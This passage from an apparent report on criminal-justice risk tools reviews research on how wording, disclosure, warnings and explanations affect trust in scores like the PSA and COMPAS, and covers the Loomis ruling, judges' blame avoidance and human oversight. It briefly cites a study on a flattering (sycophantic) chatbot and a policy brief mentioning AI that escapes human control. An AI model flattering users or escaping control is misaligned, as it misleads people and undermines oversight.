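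For each extra point of trust that participants attributed to judges, their own trust was 0.29 points higher on average. The link was weak, explaining 4.5% of the variation in their answers. The analysis also treated each person's five answers as if they came from five different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

This result is also only a correlation, and both opinions may come from the same news stories. To find out whether endorsement by judges would increase public trust, researchers would need to tell a randomly chosen group that most local judges find the score useful, then compare that group's trust with everyone else's.

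### The human alternative, the developer and the accuracy

A tool can look better or worse depending on which human it is compared with. In Kennedy and colleagues' study, professionals followed a probation officer's sentencing advice more closely than an algorithm's. But when deciding whether to issue a warrant, the same professionals relied on facial recognition more than on an eyewitness or an anonymous informant. A court that says its tool will support "human judgment" doesn't specify which human, so people have to imagine one themselves.

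There is less evidence on whether people care who developed the tool. The question is relevant because a philanthropy developed the PSA and a company sells COMPAS. Waggoner and colleagues varied the designer of a sentencing algorithm, but only alongside five other features. A cleaner test would attribute the same score to a court agency in one version and a private company in another, and would describe the formula as equally open in both. Otherwise, people might object to the company only because they assume its formula is secret.

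Langer and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that names would matter less if people also knew how accurate the system was, for instance that it had been right in 95% of test cases. Bigman and Gray's surgery experiment showed that a large advantage in accuracy can persuade people to accept an algorithm, but no risk tool has such an advantage. A court describing COMPAS honestly would have to say that it was right about 65% of the time in the Broward County data. Giving that figure without one for judges could easily lower trust in a tool that forecasts as well as they do.

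### Which wording effects have been replicated?

The best-replicated effect is that people rate machines lower than humans at decisions that seem to need human skill. Langer and colleagues based their workplace stories on a 2018 experiment by Min Kyung Lee, in which people trusted an algorithm less than a manager to evaluate employees and considered it less fair. Langer and colleagues found the same for all six names they used for the machine.

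Lee had also found no significant difference in fairness or trust between the algorithm and the manager when the task was assigning work. The later experiment found the same for fairness, but for trust only when the machine was called a "computer program" or a "robot". Trust did differ significantly under the other four names, including "algorithm", the word Lee had used, so wording can't be the only reason the two experiments disagree.

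Another replicated result is that people give slightly more weight to a forecast of reoffending when they believe it comes from an algorithm rather than a judge. This appeared in both a national sample and the professionals Kennedy and colleagues studied. The two replicated effects therefore go in opposite directions, since people object to a machine as the decision-maker but are slightly more influenced by it as an adviser, which is the role of risk tools in court.

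The differences between names for the machine need replication. They come from groups of 40 to 48 people, and earlier research doesn't fit them well. In the workplace experiment, "algorithm" did better than "artificial intelligence". But Langer and colleagues note that Lee's participants preferred a human to an "algorithm" for selecting job applicants, while participants in a study of university admissions preferred an "AI technology" to a human. The harsher reaction to a biased model and the effect of the role message on judges also come from one experiment each.

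Most of this research measured people's ratings, which may change even when their behaviour doesn't. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels lowered people's trust in a flattering chatbot but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. Kentucky's judges did change their decisions once the same forecasts came with a recommendation, but that was a new policy rather than a new name for the score. A court could test the effect of the name by printing "AI assessment" on a random half of its reports and "points score" on the rest, then comparing how often judges override each.

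## What do disclosure, warnings and explanations change?

A court that uses a risk tool can disclose that it did so, warn about the tool's limits, reveal how the tool works, or explain one person's result. People often call all of this "transparency", but a court can do any one without the others. The table shows what each would mean for the young shoplifter, and how much of each Eric Loomis received in the best-known legal dispute over a risk tool.

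| What the court does | The shoplifter and the PSA | Loomis and COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses the tool's use | "The judge saw a PSA score" | Yes, the scores were in a report he could read |
| Warns about its limits | "Nobody has tested the PSA in this county" | Partly, since the report warned against some uses |
| Reveals how it works | The nine factors and their points are public | No, the formula is a trade secret |
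| Explains the result | "Three of your five points for a new arrest come from the pending charge" | Partly, since he saw the answers behind his scores but not their weights |

### Does admitting that a tool was used lower trust?

In Fine, Berthelot and Marsh's experiment, participants rated a judge who consulted AI about 0.2 standard deviations lower on procedural justice than a judge who relied on expertise alone. People who hear nothing about a tool probably assume the judge uses expertise alone, so disclosing the tool might lower ratings by about the same amount.

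However, once a court has used a tool, it can only tell people or stay silent and risk discovery. As an invented example, suppose the court loses one unit of trust if it discloses the tool and four if it is caught staying silent. Silence then loses more trust on average if the chance of discovery is above one in four. In Dane County, both lawyers saw the PSA whenever the judge did, so a court there could hardly have kept it secret from defendants. To measure the real losses of trust, researchers would have to compare people who learn about the tool from the court with people who learn about it later from someone else.

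Evidence from real cases is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations of AI in the justice system, found no study of how AI affected people whose cases it had helped to handle in the UK.

### Why Loomis challenged his score

The facts of the case come from the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, but he said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three charges, but the plea agreement still let the judge take them into account.

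The judge sentencing Loomis received a background report with COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending. The report also included a warning that risk scores should not be used to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use the scores in sentencing. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The sentence was six years of confinement and five of supervision.

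The warning in the report had therefore not stopped the judge from citing the score as a reason to imprison someone.

Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair legal procedure. He gave three reasons:

- he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and could not check a secret formula;
- he had a right to an individual sentence, and the score was based on how a group behaves;
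- COMPAS took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. On accuracy, the court pointed out that Loomis could check the list of 21 questions and answers in his COMPAS report, and could argue that his scores were wrong. But checking the answers is of limited use. One answer listed 12 arrests. If the true number had been 11, he could have corrected it, but only a recalculation would have shown whether the correction changed his scores.

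The court found that using the score did not violate Loomis's right to an individualized sentence as long as it was one factor among several and did not determine the outcome. The court also decided that including sex made the scores more accurate, but the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used it. Loomis thought the formula treated being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it compared him only with other men. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS works and got few answers. She thought her colleagues were wrong to refuse a brief from the company that made COMPAS.

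### The limits and the warnings

Under the ruling, Wisconsin judges may consider COMPAS scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any background report with a COMPAS assessment must list the limits on its use and caution the judge that:

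- the company has refused to disclose how COMPAS weighs the facts or calculates scores;
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring;
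- the developers designed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The limits are hard to apply consistently. The court also said judges may use COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison. If two people would otherwise go to prison and the judge diverts only the one with the low score, the scores have determined which of them goes to prison, which the ruling forbids.

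Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the ruling by adding that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. That distinction is hard to draw in terms of the weight of advice, because giving the score any weight above 0 changes the judge's estimate, and no particular weight marks where considering becomes relying.

A higher court also has difficulty finding out how much weight a judge gave the score. The trial judge said afterwards that Loomis would have received exactly the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court concluded that the score had received "little or no weight". This is stated trust, from a judge who was defending a sentence. It has some value as evidence, since Green and Chen's participants had a fair idea of how much a score had influenced them, but those participants had no decision to defend.

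The warnings give a judge little help because they contain no numbers. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate minority offenders doesn't learn whether to take two points off a score of 8 or none. The court reviewed conflicting evidence from California, where a 2007 report found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 study found it reliable, although the tool's violence scale fell short of the usual standard. The justices said they were in no position to evaluate the research, so they left the uncertainty to trial judges, who are no better equipped to deal with it.

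Wisconsin's corrections department gave its own staff more practical guidance. It expected them to disagree with tools like COMPAS in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the tools don't pick up. Staff therefore know roughly how often to override a tool and what to look for.

The *Loomis* ruling may even have increased judges' trust in risk tools. Kennedy and colleagues cite the view that court endorsements of these tools, such as *Loomis*, signal to judges that the tools are reliable. On this view, a judge might pay more attention to a supreme court's decision to allow COMPAS than to five cautions in a report. Kennedy and colleagues did not test whether *Loomis* had this effect.

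### Do the Wisconsin warnings work?

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the warnings on 878 American lay people with jury experience. The researchers used 50 past cases in which they knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants saw a machine's prediction of reoffending but decided for themselves whether to grant bail.

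According to Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, a summary of the study, the warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence. They did not change bail decisions or make participants better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend.

An estimate can easily change without changing the decision. Suppose a participant would jail anyone whose risk is above 50%. The participant first puts a defendant's risk at 40%, and the machine's estimate is 70%. Without a warning, the participant gives the machine's estimate a weight of 0.5 and ends up at 55%. With a warning, the weight falls to 0.4 and the participant ends up at 52%. The participant trusts the machine less but still jails the defendant. A change this small alters the decision only for defendants whose estimated risk is already close to the threshold.

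It is also unsurprising that the warnings didn't help people spot reoffenders. To decide when to rely on a tool, people need to know which of its predictions are likely to be wrong, but nearly all the cautions apply equally to every defendant. The exception, a caution about minority offenders, applies to that whole group.

The researchers tried several changes to the experiment.

| Change | Result |
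|---|---|
| Warnings in easily understood language | Essentially the same |
| Information about the low accuracy of machine predictions as well | Essentially the same |
| Participants did not first decide without the prediction | Warnings still had no effect on bail decisions |
| More defendants who committed violent crime, with predictions of either general or violent crime | Essentially the same |
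| Feedback, and rewards for correct answers | A small, weakly significant effect |
| Feedback, rewards and strong graphical warnings | Participants followed the advice less, especially when it was closer to the truth |

The results for the plain-language version suggest that legal jargon was not the problem. The result for accuracy information is less worrying than it looks, because participants had no reason to abandon the algorithm's forecasts if they thought their own were no better.

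The graphical warnings changed participants' behaviour for the worse. Even a warning that made people reject advice at random would probably do harm. In the earlier experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, the program was right in about 64% of the cases where participants disagreed with it. If a warning had made them stick to their own forecast in ten more of those cases, chosen at random, they would have got about six wrong and four right. The participants who saw graphical warnings did worse than if they had rejected advice at random, because they rejected the better advice.

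Judges might respond to the warnings differently from the participants in the experiment. A judge who sees the same warning in every report may soon stop reading it, which would make the warnings even weaker than in the experiment. But a defence lawyer can also use the warning to argue at the hearing that nobody has tested the tool on local defendants. The experiment also concerned bail, while the court wrote its warnings for sentencing.

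Justice Abrahamson wanted to go further than the majority and require judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. Judges would have to write this explanation, whereas they can skip a warning. Researchers could test a version of this requirement by asking a random half of participants to write one specific reason the score might be wrong for the defendant they are assessing. If the requirement works, those participants should reject more bad advice than the other half without rejecting more good advice.

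### Do explanations help people use the advice?

Explanations seem more promising than warnings because they can vary from case to case. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions without AI, with an AI's advice, and with that advice plus an explanation about fairness. They agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the explanation and 56.6% with it.

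That difference could be due to chance. With so few participants, the explanation may have lowered agreement by up to 7 percentage points or raised it by up to 2. People's confidence in their decisions also didn't differ significantly between the three conditions.

The researchers measured automation bias as agreement with the AI, whether or not the AI was right. A participant who stopped following correct advice would therefore seem less biased. An explanation could also make people's decisions fairer by changing which cases they follow the AI in, but not how many. Average agreement would not show this benefit.

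*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compared types of explanation for an AI assistant in predictive policing, which uses data to forecast crime. The type of explanation made no major difference to how often participants trusted the assistant appropriately. Half wrote that they had worked out their own answer before looking at the recommendation, which left less for an explanation to influence.

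Some participants also had doubts that explaining a forecast doesn't answer, because those doubts had nothing to do with how the system worked. One participant, who rated their trust in such systems at 2 out of 10, wrote that you "cannot train a system to do policing".

### Explaining a ruling to the person who lost

Explanations may help the people a decision affects more than those who make it. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. The table shows the participants' average ratings on seven-point scales, as reported in ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*.

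| Rating | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (confidence that the process is reliable) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust (emotional confidence in the process) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

These are large changes for a few sentences of text. But if the scales ran from 1 to 7, cognitive trust was barely above the midpoint of 4 even with an explanation, and affective trust was still below it. The average participant also still leaned towards appealing. The results show that explanations reduce distrust, but not that people who lose their case come to trust the AI.

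Every group had a ruling made with AI, so the study can't show whether explanations close the gap between AI-assisted and human rulings. An explanation might raise trust in a human judge's ruling by just as much. Chen and colleagues found that the gap between human and robot judges narrowed when people could interpret the decision, but their robot decided the case alone. To test this for advisory tools, researchers would need to add two groups given a purely human ruling, one with an explanation and one without.

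The Dublin researchers think explanations work mainly by making the process seem fair. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, said an explanation signals that the court respects people's need to understand the decision. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. These percentages are less certain than they look, because the researchers varied the explanation but not how respected people felt. People who trusted the ruling for other reasons may also have felt more respected.

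If respect does most of the work, a polite explanation with little content might raise trust almost as much as an informative one.

### Can an explanation earn trust that a tool doesn't deserve?

An explanation can make people trust a poor tool and give up an appeal they would have won. Suppose a court rules against 100 people, 20 of them because of mistakes in their records. Without an explanation, 50 would appeal, including 10 of those 20. A reassuring explanation of how the tool works then persuades 10 of the 50 to accept the ruling, including two whose records were wrong. Appeals fall and trust rises, although the court's decisions are no better.

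An explanation of the individual result could have the opposite effect on people with a good case. If the shoplifter learns that a pending charge added three points to his score, and he knows the prosecutor dropped that charge last week, he has a new reason to object. Ideally, explanations should make people less likely to appeal correct scores and more likely to appeal wrong ones.

In the Dublin study, explaining how the AI reached its recommendation lowered people's intention to appeal slightly more than explaining how the AI worked. But the average effect doesn't show whether the people it deterred lacked good grounds to appeal. Researchers could test this by including an obvious factual error in the explanation for half of the participants. If those participants were no more likely to intend to appeal than the rest, the explanation would be reassuring people without helping them judge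 whether to appeal.

One reply to the objection is that courts owe defendants reasons whatever the effect on trust, partly so that defendants can correct mistakes. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court discussed *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court's lead opinion found a death sentence unfair because it rested partly on information the defendant had no chance to "deny or explain". It also discussed a case in which a Wisconsin appeals court reasoned that nobody is better placed than the defendant to correct a background report. The argument also rests on respect, since a person who loses their freedom is entitled to know why, even if the answer makes them angrier.

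The reply is a good argument for giving reasons, but not for choosing whichever explanation raises trust the most. If defendants need reasons to challenge mistakes, a court should prefer an explanation they can check. A court that uses the PSA can list nine facts and the points for each, while one that uses COMPAS can list the answers but would have to admit that it doesn't know how much each one counted. Defendants might, with good reason, trust the COMPAS score less after hearing that.

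## Who is blamed when a judge follows or overrules the tool?

Courts have to explain themselves to the public, especially when a defendant they released commits a serious crime. If a risk score is on the record, people can ask whether the judge followed it. Some legal scholars predict that judges will foresee that question and defer to the tool even when they think it is wrong.

### Why a judge might defer

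Surden (2019), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Law*, imagines a judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score. The argument has four steps:

1. If the defendant commits a crime, critics can point to a precise-looking score that the judge chose to override.
2. A judge who adopts the tool's recommendation can point to the score as a justification.
3. Following the tool is therefore safer for the judge than overruling it.
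4. So judges will tend to follow the tool even when they doubt it.

If this is right, a judge who wants to avoid criticism can show automation bias even without any faith in the tool. Surden also worries that responsibility will shift from the judge to the tool and, where a company owns the tool, from the public sector to the private sector.

Political scientists call this behaviour blame avoidance. Hartmann and Wenzelburger (2021), in *Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions*, explain that algorithms help officials avoid blame because officials with less discretion are held less responsible. The motive should be strongest where a mistake would do serious harm and attract publicity, such as when someone on bail commits a violent crime.

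But the public, like the judge, finds out about mistaken releases and not about unnecessary detention. The table applies this argument to each combination of the tool's advice and the judge's decision.

| Tool's advice | Judge's decision | Mistake the public can see | Predicted effect of the tool on blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jail | Release | A new crime | More blame, for ignoring a warning |
| Release | Release | A new crime | Less blame, because the judge has cover |
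| Jail | Jail | None | Little change |
| Release | Jail | None | Little change |

Either of the claims in the first two rows could be true without the other. Extra blame for ignoring a warning would lead judges to jail more people, while protection from blame for lenient decisions would lead them to release more. Albright's explanation of why Kentucky's judges became more lenient depends on that protection.

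### An experiment with a fatal accident

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested both claims on the American public in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*. Participants read about a judge sentencing a repeat drunk driver. In every version, the judge granted probation, and the driver then caused another accident while drunk, killing a pedestrian.

Some participants read that the judge had decided without advice. The others read that the judge had been advised by an experienced probation officer, by "a computer algorithm designed by computer scientists and criminal justice experts", or by both. The advice was either probation, which the judge accepted, or imprisonment, which the judge rejected. The algorithm therefore recommended a sentence rather than only estimating risk, but the judge always made the decision.

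Participants then rated how much blame the judge and the advisers deserved, from 1 (none) to 10 (a great deal). The researchers pooled two samples of 923 and 1,842 people, each chosen to resemble the US population. Before analysing the answers, they predicted that participants would blame the judge less for following the algorithm and more for overruling it.

People blamed the judge who followed the algorithm 9% more than the judge who had no advice, and the judge who overruled it about 6% more. These are percentages of the whole scale, so the differences are roughly 0.8 and 0.5 of a point. The judge who followed the algorithm and the probation officer together got 5.3% more blame.

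People blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result. Blame isn't a fixed quantity that people divide among those involved, which is a problem for Surden's second step.

The extra blame for overruling the algorithm fits the first step only weakly, because it did not differ significantly from the extra blame for following the algorithm or for overruling the probation officer. Overall, who gave the advice made no significant difference. If people reacted to anything, it seems to have been the fact that the judge received advice, so algorithm aversion is not a good explanation either.

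The effects are also small. The largest is 0.28 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who read about the judge following the algorithm would blame the judge more than a random person from the no-advice group about 58% of the time. The stories did not change how likely people were to vote for the judge.

By a rough calculation, a 6% increase in blame should matter little to a judge. Suppose people would give a judge without advice a blame rating of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 (an invented figure), and overruling the tool raises it to 0.66, a tenth more. Suppose also that the judge fears a mistaken release only because of the blame, and considers it 2.6 times as bad as jailing someone unnecessarily. A tenth more blame raises that ratio to 2.86, which lowers the risk above which the judge restricts a defendant from 28% to 26%. The judge would treat only defendants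 whose risk is between those two figures differently.

Some of the extra blame may come from how the stories were worded. The stories with advice differed from the story without it in more than the advice, and Ozer and colleagues acknowledge that such differences may affect the answers. Reading that a judge agreed or disagreed with someone may remind people that the judge had a choice.

The experiment also covers only the first two rows of the table, because the judge always released the driver. It can't show whether people would blame a judge for jailing someone the algorithm had recommended for probation.

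### Can people blame a machine?

In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) similarly found that people blamed the algorithm, even though it can't feel guilt or pay compensation. They ran two experiments about bail, each with 200 people. The first compared an AI adviser with a human adviser, and the second compared an AI decision-maker with a human one. They took the cases and recommendations from the Broward County data, presenting COMPAS scores of 1 to 5 as "grant bail" and 6 to 10 as "deny bail".

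Participants blamed the AI and the human about equally and held them about equally liable for harm. But they were more inclined to say that a human, rather than an AI, had the task, the authority and the obligation to protect the defendant's rights or prevent further offences. They expected both the AI and the human to justify themselves.

These experiments compared the AI with a human in the same role, so they don't show how much people would still blame a judge who was advised by the AI. But they suggest why blaming the tool might not help the judge. People can think a tool gave terrible advice and still think it was the judge's job to notice.

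A tool may shield judges from blame more effectively for other kinds of wrongdoing. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2022) reports that input from AI diffuses users' perceived responsibility for racial bias. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a biased decision is easier to attribute to a tool's design than a death that followed from one judge's choice.

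### Who blames the judge more?

Ozer and colleagues ran a second experiment with 1,423 people to find out why their predictions had failed. They kept three versions of the story, in which the judge had no advice, followed the algorithm or overruled it. Average blame did not differ significantly between the versions. The differences were in the same direction as before but smaller, so the original increases may have been partly due to chance.

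An average of zero can result from opposite reactions that cancel out. The researchers asked participants how much they trusted seven kinds of experts. Those who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33% more than those who trusted them least when the judge overruled the algorithm, and about 17% less when the judge followed it. The evidence for the second difference is weaker.

People who distrust experts seem to have thought better of a judge who overruled the algorithm. Only the minority with the highest trust in experts blamed that judge more than a judge who had received no advice. Surden's first step may therefore hold for part of the public. Judges have more to fear from ignoring a score if their voters respect experts.

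The researchers also tested whether people blame an advised judge more because they expect such a judge to be right more often. People with higher expectations did assign more blame, but reading that the judge had followed the algorithm did not raise expectations.

A better explanation for why participants blamed a judge who followed the algorithm is that they thought the judge had given up their own judgment. Participants who read this version were more likely to say that the judge should have relied less on the advice, and those who said so blamed the judge more. Many stressed in their comments that judges should decide for themselves, in part because "they hold the office".

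Ozer and colleagues estimate that this view accounts for about 66% of the effect of following the algorithm. But the total effect was not significant, and the 66% share is only 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.15 of a point on the original scale. The order of events is also uncertain, because participants gave this opinion after learning about the death. Someone already angry with the judge might well conclude that the judge should have thought harder.

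Still, the explanation fits what people say about courts in general. Participants in Fine, Berthelot and Marsh's study thought much less of a judge who relied entirely on AI than of one who also used their own expertise. A judge who tells an angry public "I followed the score" may be admitting to the kind of reliance on AI that people object to.

### The blame that judges expect

The experiments undercut the claim that the public blames judges less for following a tool, but Surden's conclusion depends only on whether judges believe that claim.

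Many judges fear public blame. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large US criminal courts, each of which used a different conventional statistical tool. Judges in one county spoke of a "[local newspaper] rule", which one judge defined as not wanting to be in tomorrow's paper for today's decision. Another described the "worst nightmare" of setting a lower bond for someone who then hurts a person. Judges in two of the four counties also had to stand for re-election.

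Some judges used the score to protect themselves from blame. One admitted citing it to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up. Most hearings Esthappan observed began with a statement that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the judge's decisions. When the score didn't support their decision, judges said "despite the [risk score]" and briefly gave their own reason.

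Esthappan found that the judges invoked scores when doing so was politically useful and otherwise ignored them, and that they faced no political consequences for being harsher than the score indicated. In one hearing, a public defender was citing a low score as a reason for release when the judge interrupted and ordered detention because the defendant had carried a gun with an extended magazine. The judge may have been right about the danger, since the score left out weapons, but detention was also the safer decision for the judge.

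Hartmann and Wenzelburger expected to find blame avoidance in Eau Claire County, Wisconsin, where courts used COMPAS, but the people they interviewed didn't mention it and talked instead about having better information. One compared sentencing without a tool to throwing darts. This is weak evidence that the motive is absent, because the researchers conducted only six interviews and didn't ask directly about blame, and officials may be reluctant to volunteer it.

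One practitioner they interviewed said that when lawyers bring a plea agreement to court, the judge now first asks whether anyone has done a COMPAS assessment, and that the lawyers had "better have a reason" if not. Lawyers and judges may therefore use a tool because colleagues expect it, whatever the public thinks.

Esthappan also cites a national survey in which 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial scores, while 79% said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. So at least 16% of the judges must usually have decided in line with the tool without usually agreeing with its scores. Surden's argument predicts such judges, but a judge could also disagree with a score and reach the recommended decision for other reasons. For example, the judge might think a defendant's risk is higher than the tool estimates but still low enough for release.

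### Elections and alarming cases

If fear of blame affects judges' decisions, the effect should be larger when voters are paying attention. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the vote.

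The judges followed the tool's harsh advice most in the weeks near an election, when a visible mistake would have hurt them most. This is the best evidence for Surden's conclusion. Trust in the tool is an unlikely explanation, because an election doesn't make its forecasts more accurate. The extra detention did little good, as the rate of misconduct before trial barely changed.

But the judges may have wanted to look tough rather than to avoid overruling a score. If they also jailed more people whom the tool recommended for release, that would suggest they wanted to look tough, because a judge who only feared ignoring a warning would have no reason to do so.

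Alarm may also lead judges to overrule the tool. As mentioned earlier, judges in the mid-Atlantic city detained more low-risk defendants after a case of serious violence. Angelova and colleagues found that the increase was concentrated among defendants who resembled the people typically arrested for such crimes, and that it did not detectably improve the judges' accuracy. They interpret it as an overreaction to a vivid event, though fear of being the next judge in the news could have the same effect.

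Judges in that city overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, so fear of blame doesn't make judges follow every harsh recommendation. Where it does influence them, it seems to push them towards detention more than towards following the tool, so a judge who fears blame can follow a high score but ignore a low one.

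## What should a court do with this evidence?

A court that adopts a risk tool may want judges to follow it more often, to follow it only when it is more likely to be right than they are, or to use it in a way the public accepts. People often call all three "trust", but a policy that achieves one can work against the others.

Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 defendants whom a judge, deciding alone, would jail. The tool is right about 60 of them and wrong about 40. The table compares invented results for three policies.

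| Policy | Times the judge follows the tool | Correct decisions | Public rating of the court (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges need permission to override | 90 | 58 | 3.2 |
| Judges override freely after checking the record | 60 | 80 | 3.3 |
| Judges get no score | 0 | 40 | 3.4 |

Under the first policy, the judge overrides ten recommendations roughly at random. Under the second, the judge overrides 40, and the tool was wrong in 30 of those. Each policy comes first on one measure. The ratings follow the order that Fine, Berthelot and Marsh found, in which people preferred a judge who used no AI and least liked one who relied on it completely.

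Getting judges to follow the tool more often helps only if the tool forecasts better than they do. Public approval is a more important aim, but a court can win approval it doesn't deserve. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) separate trust from trustworthiness and point out that both trust and mistrust can be misplaced. People who have faced discrimination may also have good reason to doubt official assurances. Calibrated reliance is therefore the best main aim, with public acceptance as a limit on how a court pursues it.

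### Fewer overrides, better oversight or no scores?

Reformers who want fewer overrides can point to the mid-Atlantic city, where 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it. They can also cite Ho's conclusion that following Virginia's tool would reduce both incarceration and reoffending, although Ho's figures don't establish that.

Fewer overrides don't necessarily mean fewer people in jail. In Dane County, judges who saw the PSA's advice set cash bail in 26% of cases, and their override rates imply that the tool recommended it in about 35%. If the judges had always followed the tool, they would have set cash bail for over a third more people, even though the tool did worse than the judges.

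Critics of human oversight have a different complaint. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for a person to oversee a government algorithm. Ten of them concerned either criminal risk tools or a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Green argues that such policies have two flaws:

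- most research suggests that people can't reliably do the oversight the policies ask of them;
- the promise of oversight makes faulty tools look acceptable, and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to the person who uses the tool.

This criticism applies well to *Loomis*. The Wisconsin court allowed judges to use a tool with a secret formula and no local testing, on the condition that they read warnings about it. In a later experiment, those warnings didn't change lay people's bail decisions.

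Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, rather than banning algorithms generally or letting them decide alone. The agency would have to provide evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the case, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. The PSA would probably have failed this test in Dane County, where judges decided no more accurately with it than without it. But public review can also go wrong, as in Pennsylvania, where years of hearings led the sentencing commission to remove so much from its tool that judges had nothing useful left to consult.

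Other opponents would reject a score even if it were accurate and popular. *A Line in the Sand*, a policy brief by Adler, Antoine and Varshney from the US Center for Justice Innovation, calls for a moratorium on any AI in criminal justice that would affect people's liberty. It would still allow AI to summarise case notes or suggest services for a client. The brief quotes Sara Friedman of the Council of State Governments Justice Center, who says a system that takes away people's liberty "shouldn't be using AI to do this."

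It is unclear whether the moratorium would cover the PSA. Adler and colleagues describe pretrial risk algorithms as an earlier technology, and many of their worries concern newer systems that produce false information or escape human control. But someone who objects to jailing people based on a forecast should also object to using a points score to do it.

That objection also applies to judges who forecast without a tool. If the law requires a bail judge to consider whether a defendant will return to court, the judge still has to make a forecast when the score is removed. A consistent opponent would also have to seek changes to the legal grounds for detention. Adler and colleagues also suggest using the same methods to estimate the risk that incarceration poses to the defendant, which existing scores leave out.

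### Screeners who caught a faulty score

The best evidence for leaving people free to override a risk score comes from Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, where workers decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20 for most calls, which combined forecasts of whether a child would be placed outside the home and whether someone would call about the child again. When the placement forecast reached 18, the system labelled the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

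A technical fault fed the model some wrong inputs. Most of the resulting scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked whether workers had followed the wrong ones.

Workers often noticed when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. The workers' extra concern therefore seems to have been justified by these outcomes as well as by the corrected scores.

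They were less good at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory, and still investigated 57% of those that should not have had the label. They rejected the other 43%, even though doing so required a supervisor's approval.

The tool also influenced which calls workers investigated, though they did not always follow it. The share of calls they investigated stayed at about 45%, but among calls whose correct score made investigation mandatory, the share rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after.

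These results don't refute Green, because the workers had an unusually good chance of catching the errors. They could hear the allegation and look up the family's records, which still contained the correct facts. They had also learned the job before they started using the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that both helped, but they studied past decisions and couldn't test this. A judge who sees only a score, or who has never worked without one, might do worse.

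The workers also corrected a particular kind of error, a score calculated from wrong facts. It is harder to spot a correctly calculated score that is a poor forecast, and most judges in the mid-Atlantic city couldn't. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a Maryland study in which judges received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount the ones that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

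A court should therefore let judges override the tool's score and give them the facts behind it. This protects defendants against clerical errors even if judges can't forecast better than the tool.

### What should the judge see and write down?

Showing a recommendation changes decisions more reliably than showing a score alone. The evidence from Kentucky is fairly strong, because judges there already had the forecasts and became more lenient when a recommendation was added. But this evidence doesn't show that judges make better decisions with recommendations.

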